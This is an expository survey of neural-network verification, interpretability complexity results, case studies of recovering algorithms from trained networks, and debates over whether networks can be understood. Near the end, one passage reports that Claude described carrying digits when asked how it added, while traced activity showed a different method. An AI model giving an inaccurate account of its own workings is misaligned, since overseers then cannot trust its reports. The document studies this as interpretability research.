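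Katz and colleagues tested the program on 45 networks of 300 units each from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. They proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. The program could skip many of the units, which reduced the search by at least a factor of ten.

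### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best programs now compute, for every unit, a range certain to contain its value. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, that settles whether the unit is on or off. The program then splits the remaining cases and repeats the calculation. In the main part of the competition, the winner proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182.

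The competition's networks range from about 100 weights to 138 million, but the number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard the tasks are. For example, some tasks for the largest network, an image classifier, allow only one pixel to change. Another set of tasks uses two vision transformers, which their designers limited to two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights because transformers are hard to verify. A language model with 70 billion weights is almost a million times larger than these transformers.

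Another set of tasks gives a rough idea of how often verification fails in practice. For six image classifiers with 10,000 test images each, a leading verifier had to determine whether slightly changing the brightness of an image's pixels could change the classifier's answer. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it failed to finish 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or about 5%. The failure rate ranged from 1.3% for one classifier to 14.3% for another. So most of the tasks were feasible, although the problem is NP-complete in general. But each task covered only small changes to a single image, and the classifiers had gone through *certified training*, which aims to make such proofs easier to find.

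A verifier's proof also doesn't quite apply to a fully specified network, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Programs can round differently, so an input very close to the boundary between two answers can be a counterexample in one program and not in another. The competition deals with this by running every proposed counterexample in a fixed version of one program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but still dependent on the software.

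The organisers also use the link with logical formulas to look for bugs in the verifiers. They build networks from 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones, so they know the right answers in advance.

### Transformers

For transformers, the corresponding question, called *satisfiability*, is whether at least one text makes the transformer answer "yes". This is harder to answer because a transformer can take texts of different lengths. According to *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), no algorithm can answer it for every transformer with hard attention and a sufficiently expressive way of scoring positions, if texts can be arbitrarily long.

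A limit on the length makes the problem decidable for every kind of transformer, since a program can then try every text. If the limit is written in binary, a few digits are enough to allow very long texts, and the problem is then at least as hard as any in NEXPTIME, the analogue of NP in which proofs can be exponentially long. The problem is decidable without any limit on length for transformers with fixed-width arithmetic, and it is in NEXPTIME. This fits the earlier proof that rounding stops a single transformer from distinguishing very long texts.

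### Explaining single decisions

Verification asks whether a network has a certain property, but someone whose loan application a network has rejected will want to know why. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measure how hard it is to answer such questions for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs:

- A *perceptron* is a single threshold unit.
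- A *free binary decision diagram* asks about one input at a time, with each answer determining the next question, and never asks about the same input twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case.
- A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) is a feedforward network with hidden layers, here with the activation function R.

Suppose a perceptron outputs yes if 3a + 2b + 2c is at least 4, and that a, b and c are all 1. Changing any one input leaves the answer at yes, since the total is still at least 4. Changing a and b reduces the total to 2, so the smallest change that reverses the answer involves two inputs. Setting a and b to 1 also guarantees a yes, whatever c is. It is easy to find the smallest change that reverses an answer, or a set of inputs that guarantees it, because each input adds a fixed amount to the total. A program can start with the largest weights. In an MLP, the effect of one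 input can depend on all the others.

| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse it? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee it? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer inputs guarantee it? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

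In a coNP problem, the "no" answers have easily checked proofs. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems in which checking a proposed answer can be as hard as an NP-complete problem, and #P contains problems of counting solutions. Theorists believe that all the "complete" problems in the table take more than polynomial time.

Questions about MLPs are never easier to answer than the same questions about the other two models, and they are usually harder, which agrees with the common view that MLPs are less interpretable. But neither of the simpler models is the easier one for every question, and counting is as hard for a perceptron as for an MLP. A finer analysis in the same paper suggests that some questions are harder to answer for deep MLPs than for shallow ones.

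Later work extends the comparison to other kinds of explanation. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) shows that finding how many inputs could change without affecting the decision is in P for perceptrons and decision diagrams but NP-complete for MLPs. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations that have to hold only for realistic inputs, since many combinations of input values never occur. The complexity of MLPs still largely determines how hard these questions are.

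All these results measure running time against the size of the model, which favors decision trees. A decision tree that tests whether an image of 784 black or white pixels has an even number of white ones needs 2⁷⁸⁴ leaves, while a small network can do the same job. A program could answer most questions about the tree in time polynomial in the number of leaves, but with so many leaves that would take too long to be practical.

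Barceló and colleagues claim only that computational complexity is a formal notion of interpretability worth comparing with people's intuitions, not that it is the right definition. Even if we could answer every question in the table quickly, we still wouldn't have a readable procedure, because each answer is about one decision.

### Finding circuits inside a network

Interpretability researchers often look for what they call a *circuit*, a set of units and connections within a trained network that does a particular job by itself. If the circuit is much smaller than the network, finding it would bring us closer to a readable procedure than explaining single decisions would.

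Even checking a proposed circuit can be hard. We can see this by adding one unit to the networks that Katz and colleagues built from formulas. If y₁ to yₙ are the clauses, let the output be

R(y₁ + … + yₙ − n + 1),

and allow only 0 and 1 as inputs. The output is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Now suppose someone proposes that the output unit alone, with all its connections removed, does the same job as the whole network. That tiny circuit always outputs 0, so the proposal is correct exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. Any method that could check such proposals quickly for all networks could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Searching for the smallest circuit adds the problem of choosing between the possible parts, and a network with k connections has 2ᵏ sets of them.

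Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed problems of this kind in a 2024 paper on complexity-theoretic limits to reverse-engineering networks and a 2025 paper on circuit discovery. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

### Worst cases, typical cases and approximate answers

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, so it doesn't show how often a trained network is hard to analyse. Verifiers can answer many useful questions about small networks within minutes.

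Approximate answers can also take far less computation than exact ones. Counting the input settings for which the network answers yes is #P-complete for MLPs, but about 10,000 random settings are enough to estimate the proportion to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. That number doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has. If a short description of a network agrees with it on all of 3,000 random inputs, we can be about 95% confident that the description is wrong on fewer than one input in a thousand from the same source.

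Sampling is much less useful for showing that something never happens. Suppose a network encodes a formula with 100 variables that only one assignment satisfies. A random test has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of finding that assignment, so the false claim that the network always outputs 0 would almost certainly pass any realistic number of tests. Whether sampling is good enough therefore depends on whether rare failures matter. An estimate made with inputs from one source also may not hold for inputs from another.

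The same theorems apply to ordinary software. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Python program will stop. For example, a few lines of code can search until they find an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and nobody knows whether that search would ever end. Programmers still understand a great deal of software because they write it to be understood. They divide it into parts with separate purposes, give the parts meaningful names, and avoid code whose behaviour they can't explain.

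Ordinary training reduces errors on the training examples, so a tangled network that makes few errors scores as well as a tidy one. But nobody trains networks to encode difficult formulas, so there is no reason to expect them to resemble the worst cases in the proofs. The theorems don't settle whether a trained network has a short, clear description.

Some training methods, such as certified training, deliberately favour networks that are easier to analyse. This is a little like writing software so that a machine can check it. One of the image classifiers from the verification tests got 83.5% of its test images right, and for 66.0% of the test images the verifier could also prove that small changes to the pixels would not affect the correct answer. But a proof that the network will still label an image as a dog when the pixels change slightly doesn't describe how it recognises dogs.

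## Case studies: recovering a readable procedure from a trained network

To find out whether a particular trained network has a short, clear description, researchers have to examine how its parts work. They often say that a network "implements" an algorithm, meaning a method someone might recognise rather than just the network's own arithmetic.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, considers a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might double the input and then add two, or add one and then double. Inputs and outputs alone can't show which method it uses, because 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are always equal. On the standard proposal, a network implements an algorithm if it has parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps. A network that doubles first would have a part whose value is 2x, and one that adds first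 would have a part whose value is x + 1.

Morrison objects that researchers have found such parts for only a handful of tasks in a handful of networks, perhaps because most networks don't have them. Some philosophers and neuroscientists have concluded that neural networks can't be understood in terms of algorithms at all. Morrison instead proposes looking at how quickly a network learns related tasks. For example, a network that computes 2x + 2 might double and then add two, in which case it can learn 4x + 2 with one change but needs two for 4x + 4. If it adds one and then doubles, one change gives 4(x + 1), which is 4x + 4, and 4x + 2 takes two. A network that has memorised four separate answers has to change all four for either new task.

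To illustrate this, Morrison trained two small networks on the original task from different starting weights, then retrained them on six related tasks. One network learned 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12 faster, and the other learned 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2 faster. By Morrison's definition, the first network does not implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), while the second does not implement 2(x + 1) but might implement 2x + 2.

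This definition gives an answer even when nobody can find the parts. But Morrison accepts that the answer depends on the learning rule as well as the weights, so two identical copies of a network could implement different algorithms because their owners would retrain them differently. The definition also doesn't show what happens inside a network on a given input. Most case studies try to find that out, and they rely on the standard proposal.

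### Extracting finite automata

A recurrent network moves from state to state, as a finite automaton does. In 1996, Omlin and Giles published a method for extracting an automaton from such a network. It divides each unit's range of values into equal intervals, and each combination of intervals, or box, becomes one state of the automaton. The method starts from the network's initial state, feeds in every symbol, records which box the network moves to, and continues from there. Omlin and Giles demonstrated it on networks with 8 units. With two intervals per unit, the number of boxes grows from 256 for 8 units to 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, for 50 units.

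Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoid fixing the boxes in advance. (The same three researchers later showed that LSTMs can count.) They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which reconstructs an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of query:

- Membership query: is this string in the language?
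- Equivalence query: is this automaton correct? If not, the answer must include a string on which it is wrong.

Suppose the language consists of the strings with an even number of 1s. Membership queries show that the empty string, 0 and 11 belong to it and that 1 and 10 do not. From these five answers L* builds the correct two-state automaton, and an equivalence query confirms it.

Running a trained network is enough to answer a membership query. No algorithm can answer equivalence queries for every recurrent network with unlimited precision, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second, rougher automaton, made by grouping the network's internal states. At first all the states are in one group. When the two automata disagree about a string, the program runs the network on that string to check whether the automaton from L* is wrong. If it is, L* receives the string as a counterexample.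 Otherwise the grouping was too coarse, and the program splits a group. The process ends when the two automata agree, although both could still differ from the network.

Weiss and colleagues tested this method on networks trained on seven standard languages, each recognizable by an automaton with five states or fewer. The method recovered the right automaton every time, in under two seconds. They then trained 54 networks on randomly generated regular languages, and for 36 of them the method recovered exactly the language used in training. When they tried Omlin and Giles's method on such networks, it hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds and had often produced more than 60,000 states.

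Extraction failed on an LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but the extraction soon revealed that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes this network. Someone who saw only the test scores would have concluded that it recognised email addresses, and that short, readable description would have been wrong.

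### Addition modulo 113

The best-known example of recovering a procedure from a transformer is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. The network received each number as one of 113 symbols, with nothing to indicate their order. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

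The method that Nanda and colleagues found works like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because a hand that turns past 12 takes the remainder automatically. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

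sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and smaller for the others. Attention can compute the products in these identities because it multiplies information by weights that depend on the input.

One circle doesn't separate the answers well enough. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and the answer off by 8 about 1.4.

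Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's weights and tested it by altering the network. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores for all possible answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced its loss by 70%, so the parts of the scores that the account doesn't cover were mostly harmful noise. Four more networks with different starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each. The account is less complete for individual units, since a formula with a single frequency fitted only 433 of the 512 units in the feedforward layer well.

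Training also included weight decay, which keeps pushing the weights towards zero. Without it or some similar pressure, the networks memorised the training pairs and never generalised. Nanda and colleagues argue that this happens because the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. A training method can therefore favour a tidy solution even if its designers only meant to keep the weights small.

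### Three descriptions of one function

There are now several ways to describe what this network does. The dimensions that Nanda and colleagues list imply about 227,000 weights.

| Description | Length | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | 12,769 entries | Any pattern in the answers |
| Weights and the rules for using them | About 227,000 numbers | Nothing about the computation, but no pattern is visible |
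| "Add and take the remainder after division by 113" | One sentence | How the network gets the answer |

The network has about 18 times as many weights as the table has entries, so, unlike a language model, it is longer than its table.

The one-sentence description counts as a readable procedure because it is much shorter than the weights, easy to follow, and almost always gives the network's answer. But Nanda and colleagues knew it before they trained any network, and it would be equally true of a network that had memorised the whole table. It also can't be used to predict which wrong answer comes second, or what happens if someone removes part of the network. The trigonometric description can be used to predict both, but it takes about a page and requires the list of frequencies, which differs from one trained network to the next.

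### The Clock and the Pizza

Similar networks can use a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that every position always got the same weight, attention could no longer multiply, but the network still learned the task by a method they call the Pizza.

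The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4 o'clock. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2, with the second nearer the centre, and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8, so finding that line gives the answer. The network needs only absolute values to do this, which ordinary units can easily compute.

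The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the two sums are different. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. The network compensates by using six circles. It got 32.8% of the pairs right with one circle and all of them right with six.

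If a network uses the Pizza method, its score for the right answer should fall as the two inputs get closer to opposite points on a circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the main circles of the fixed-attention network one at a time, a formula with this property explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

However, Zhong and colleagues could apply these formulas only to networks that arranged the numbers in circles, which were a minority even on this simple task. Among their one-layer transformers, 34% met their strict criterion for circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves those networks' methods for later work.

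Researchers also dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the values that enter the feedforward layer of trained networks, including two published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each type. In both, the values formed the filled disc that comes from adding two points on a circle, as in the Pizza method. The team found the same pattern across hundreds of networks and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

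*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already argued that both types approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5.

Part of the disagreement is about which part of the network to examine. Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the final scores and how they change with the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mostly studied the units that produce those scores. If Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich are right that there is no general criterion for when two programs are the same algorithm, better measurements may not end the dispute.

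A network can also look unreadable because researchers have described it in the wrong notation. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one networks use for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds a simple structure after rewriting each number as a power. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, and the network does this addition in much the same way as the networks trained to add.

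### Translating transformers into programs

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse one network. A more general approach is to translate transformers into RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations match those of a transformer. This family includes C-RASP, which helps predict which tasks transformers extend to longer inputs. Compilers already do the reverse and turn RASP programs into transformers, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains, so the researcher knows in advance which program a compiled transformer contains.

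Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work in the opposite direction, turning ordinary trained transformers into programs. They first rewrite the whole transformer as a program, which is exact if layer normalization can be replaced by a linear operation. They then simplify the program by removing every part that makes little difference to the output and replacing the remaining matrices with simple named operations where possible. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The final program computes how often each character occurs and outputs the most frequent.

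Huang and colleagues counted a translation as successful if the program matched the transformer's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. An input counted as a match only if every predicted token was the same. They trained the transformers on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150.

| Tasks | Worked on longer strings? | Number of tasks | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
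| Algorithmic, such as sorting | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The programs are often short enough to check by eye. To sort a list, the transformer repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. For strings with one type of bracket nested at most four deep, it compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. Another opening bracket is allowed if the difference is below four, and the string may end if the difference is zero. A counter is enough for this language, so the transformer doesn't need a stack.

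These results support the idea that transformers extend to longer inputs when they have learned a simple program. Huang and colleagues interpret the failures on the other six tasks as a sign that those transformers contain no short program. That may be right, but a failed translation doesn't prove it, because the method also failed for five languages on which the transformers did extend to longer strings. Even a program that counts as a success can disagree with the transformer on up to 10% of inputs.

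### Several algorithms for one network

Even when a recovered procedure fits, another might fit equally well. The XOR network from earlier, for example, outputs 1 when its OR unit is on and its AND unit is off. One reader might describe the method as "some but not all of the inputs are 1", and another as "exactly one input is 1". Both descriptions fit every unit on every input, and they would differ only if the network had a third input.

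In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for this kind of ambiguity. They used networks that compute simple Boolean functions and are small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits within a network could reproduce its behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the usual tests for the same network. Finding a circuit, which can be hard in the worst case, may therefore not be enough to identify a single algorithm.

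Many of the usual tests are based on *causal abstraction*, which makes the standard proposal about parts and steps more precise. The researcher maps the network's internal values to the algorithm's intermediate values, then changes the internal values and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. For example, if a network computes 2(x + 1) by adding first, setting the part that represents x + 1 to 6 should make the output 12, whatever the input.

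Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map from the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Intuitively, a complicated map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If a network's internal values still identify the inputs a and b, a powerful map can calculate a + b from them, making it look as though the network had computed the sum.

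The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can compute little themselves. Sutter and colleagues point out that this relies on an assumption about how networks store information, and that without it there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. The assumption seems to hold for the modular addition network. Nanda and colleagues found cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) by taking weighted sums of the units' values, and the network uses the same sums to produce its answer. Their account is therefore much better supported than one that needed a complicated map, although Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disagree about the earlier steps.

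Another reply is that we don't always have to choose between two correct descriptions. Both descriptions of the XOR network predict all its outputs, so either is enough for someone who only wants those predictions. The choice matters when someone wants to modify the network or predict its behavior on new kinds of input. Méloux and colleagues discuss requiring an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which would at least reduce the number of candidates.

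### Arithmetic inside language models

Researchers have also looked for such procedures in language models, which learn arithmetic along with everything else. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark describe one for addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). Circles are useful even though ordinary addition has no modulus, because a circle with ten positions gives the last digit of a sum and one with a hundred gives the last two.

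*Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math with a Bag of Heuristics* gives a rather different answer in its title. A heuristic here is a rule that narrows down the answer without determining it. For example, two numbers between 45 and 49 have a sum between 90 and 98, and a number ending in 7 plus one ending in 8 gives a number ending in 5. Together these rules give 47 + 48 = 95, though neither is a method for adding. If a model relied on hundreds of such rules, each might be readable but the full list too long to help much. The two views may be less opposed than they sound, since a circle that gives only the last digit is also a rule of this kind.

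Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studies such questions with *attribution graphs*, which trace how a model's internal features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. A graph for one sum is not yet a procedure for addition, since it doesn't cover every input as a program does. Huang and colleagues make a similar criticism of circuits in general, which usually apply only to inputs of a certain form and length.

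A complete account of addition would still cover only a tiny part of what a language model does. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they suggest that it might contain short programs for particular tasks. Some evidence for this comes from *induction heads*, attention heads in language models that work in the same way as their program for copying a string without repeated symbols. The program records, at each position, which symbol came just before. It then finds the position whose preceding symbol matches the current one and copies the symbol there. Similarly, if "Ada Lovelace" occurs early in a text, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada".

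The small networks show that ordinary training can produce a procedure that people can read and sometimes confirm in detail. They are not a representative sample, because researchers chose tasks that already had a short description and could check their findings against it. A model with 70 billion weights is about 300,000 times larger than Nanda and colleagues' network, and nobody has such a description for most of what it does.

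## Whether the formal facts show that networks can be understood

Researchers have recovered readable procedures from a few small networks, but nobody has recovered one from a whole language model. Some people think computability theory can settle in advance whether anyone ever will, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

### From "algorithm" to "understandable"

The optimistic inference runs as follows:

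1. A fully specified network is an algorithm.
2. People can understand algorithms.
3. Therefore people can understand fully specified networks.

The first premise holds for a single pass or a reply of limited length, but the second is ambiguous. If understanding an algorithm means being able to carry out every step, the second premise is true, but the conclusion is only that a clerk could run the network by hand, taking a few thousand years per token. If it means having a readable procedure, the premise is false for most algorithms.

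There are 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of 20 bits, and a feedforward network with about a million hidden units, one for each possible input, can compute any of them. Four pages of text take up roughly 100,000 bits, so there are fewer than 2^100,001 descriptions of that length or shorter. Therefore, at most one function in 2^948,575 has an exact description that fits on four pages.

"People can understand algorithms" is a reasonable generalization, but it doesn't show that people can understand a particular algorithm, just as "people can eat mushrooms" doesn't show that a particular mushroom is safe to eat. The claim about algorithms sounds true because the ones we learn at school, such as long division, were designed and taught by people.

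Training doesn't choose functions at random, so the counting argument doesn't show that trained networks are unreadable. Still, anyone who argues that they can be understood needs another premise, about what training produces. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, explicitly states one, the "Explanatory View Hypothesis" that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. A network with random weights is just as much an algorithm, but nobody expects it to contain an explanation, so only work on trained networks can support this hypothesis.

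### From "Turing-complete" to "incomprehensible"

The pessimistic inference starts from a different theorem:

1. Neural networks are Turing-complete.
2. For any non-trivial question about behaviour, no algorithm gives the right answer for every machine in a Turing-complete class (Rice's theorem).
3. Therefore nobody can understand a trained neural network.

The first premise is false for a fixed system that stores nothing outside its window. A pessimist can repair the argument by replacing "undecidable" with "too slow in the worst case", which does apply to finite networks. The repaired argument still has the original's main fault of applying a result about a class of machines to a single member of that class.

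Rice's theorem doesn't rule out an answer for a particular machine. If the question is whether a given program ever halts, one of two trivial programs, "print yes" or "print no", gives the right answer. We may not know which, and finding out may be hard, but the theorem doesn't stop us from finding a proof. Arguing from the theorem that a network can't be understood also uses "understand" in two senses, first as having a mechanical test that never fails and then as knowing how one machine works.

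Whether a theorem about a class applies to a particular network depends on the theorem's logical form:

| Form of the result | Example | What follows for one trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Some member can do it | Some recurrent network simulates a universal Turing machine | Nothing |
| No one method works for all members | No algorithm can tell whether any two recurrent networks are equivalent | Nothing about a particular pair |
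| No member can do it | No single-pass transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision solves a problem outside TC0 | The same limit, under the same conditions |

Both inferences rely on results of the first two kinds or on none at all. The third kind is the useful one in practice.

A more careful pessimist starts from circuits instead of Turing machines. A trained language model looks more like a huge circuit that a search produced because it usually gives good outputs than like a program someone wrote to solve a stated problem. A circuit for inputs of one size can exploit coincidences, and some circuits may work for reasons that have no short proof. Since training keeps whatever reduces the loss, the pessimist sees no reason to expect the resulting network to be explicable, and concludes that it is better to study training itself than the networks it produces.

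This gives us a reason not to expect readable procedures, but it doesn't prove that there are none. At least one search of this kind did find a tidy procedure, the trigonometric method for addition modulo 113. The failure of one formal framework also doesn't show that others will fail. A theory of typical trained networks may need different tools, such as the study of how the loss changes around good weights.

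Gyges predicts, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, that if a system were optimised until it contained nothing superfluous, the only correct explanation of its behaviour would be the system itself, and if it were also very large, nobody could understand it. This seems right for exact explanations, but most useful explanations leave things out. Present networks also contain much that is superfluous. For example, removing everything except the main frequencies from the addition network's scores improved its performance.

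### Whether we understand networks because we built them

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the premise of most of this discussion. "Mysterianism" is the view that people cannot understand the human mind. Guest and colleagues think that applying it to engineered systems is inappropriate at best and malicious at worst. They list what we know about networks:

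- the mechanism, because people designed and built it
- the functional role, meaning what the network is for
- the mathematical function that the network is supposed to approximate

They conclude that the word "understanding" has no technical meaning in claims that nobody understands these systems, and that it helps sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious. They point out that pendulums and databases also behave in ways nobody can fully predict or control, yet experts understand both.

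An earlier round of this dispute began in 2023, when the computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote in Communications of the ACM that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". A later article in the same magazine disputed his claim.

Guest and colleagues are right that Welsh's sentence is too sweeping, because thousands of people can write down the architecture and the training method. They are also right that unpredictability doesn't show a lack of understanding. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, moves chaotically, but its equations fit on a page and explain why its motion is hard to predict. Finally, they are right that ignorance of how a network works is no evidence that it has a mind.

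The pendulum is still a poor comparison for a trained network. Its equations contain a few lengths and masses, whereas a language model's equations contain billions of constants that no person chose. According to Gyges, we understand the matrices, the training method and the objective, but mostly not the result of training. Gyges observes that engineers normally take a device apart because its maker won't tell them how it works, but here they have to take apart devices they made themselves.

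### The missing level

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, summarise them as follows:

- Computational: what problem does the system solve?
- Algorithmic: how does it represent information, and by what steps does it change those representations?
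- Implementation: which physical parts carry out the steps?

Suppose three programs are meant to give the weekday for any date. The first looks it up in a stored calendar for 1901 to 2099. The second counts the days from a known Monday, treating every fourth year as a leap year. The third also counts days, but does not treat 2100 as a leap year. All three agree on every date from 1901 to 2099. For 1 March 2100, the first gives no answer, the second is off by one day and the third is right. The programs differ at the algorithmic level, and a user who knew only what they were for and what chip they ran on would not foresee the failures.

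The three kinds of knowledge that Guest and colleagues list belong to the computational level and the implementation level, which for a network usually includes the weights and the arithmetic. None of them belongs to the algorithmic level, which most interpretability researchers have in mind when they say that we don't understand a network.

Even at the computational level, we can know what function a network was meant to compute without knowing which function it actually computes. Weiss and colleagues knew that their LSTM was meant to recognize email addresses, yet it accepted "25.net", which isn't one.

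We can't learn how a model works just by asking it. Gyges reports that when Claude explains how it added two numbers, it describes carrying digits in the usual way, but researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had used a different method.

### From one unit to billions

Guest and colleagues also ask why someone who understands one unit would not also understand thousands of them. A unit does roughly the same arithmetic as logistic regression, a standard and well-understood statistical method.

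Understanding one unit carries over to a whole network in the clerk's sense, because someone who can do the arithmetic for one unit can do it for a billion, given time. But knowing what each unit does is not enough to know what they do together, and the XOR network is already large enough to show this. Suppose one threshold unit with weights v and w and bias b could compute XOR. Its total would have to be above 0 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so v + b > 0 and w + b > 0. It would have to be at most 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so b ≤ 0 and v + w + b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives v + w + 2b > 0, but adding the last two gives v + w + 2b ≤ 0. This is a contradiction, so no single unit can compute XOR, although three units together can. We can't tell from the description of a unit which of the many possible functions a given set of three computes, because that depends on how they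 are connected.

Physicists explain a gas without following every molecule, and some neuroscientists hope for a similar intermediate description of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that the analogy holds. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, so averages such as temperature capture most of what matters. Each cell in a brain may be different and may carry traces of everything since the animal's birth, and artificial units are similar. Swapping the speeds of two molecules would not change the pressure of a gas, but moving a few important weights in a network might stop it from working.

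To know whether a network has memorised its examples or learned to generalise, we need to know about its method as well as its data. Guest and colleagues compare networks with databases and accept that we don't understand the data a network holds in compressed form, which might suggest that only the data are obscure. But compression needs a method, and the same data can lead to different methods. Nanda and colleagues' networks learned to add when trained with weight decay, but only memorised their examples without it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the shift from memorising to generalising typically comes with a fall in the network's internal complexity, measured for instance by the length of its shortest description.

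### What Turing-completeness adds to the dispute

One reply to Guest and colleagues is that networks are Turing-complete, so they can in principle run any algorithm, whereas logistic regression can do only one thing. On this view, we can't know what a trained network is doing until we look inside.

Guest and colleagues hold that networks, as statistical models, can provide nothing but correlations. If "correlations" is meant to exclude carrying out a procedure step by step, a single constructed network that simulates a Turing machine refutes this general claim.

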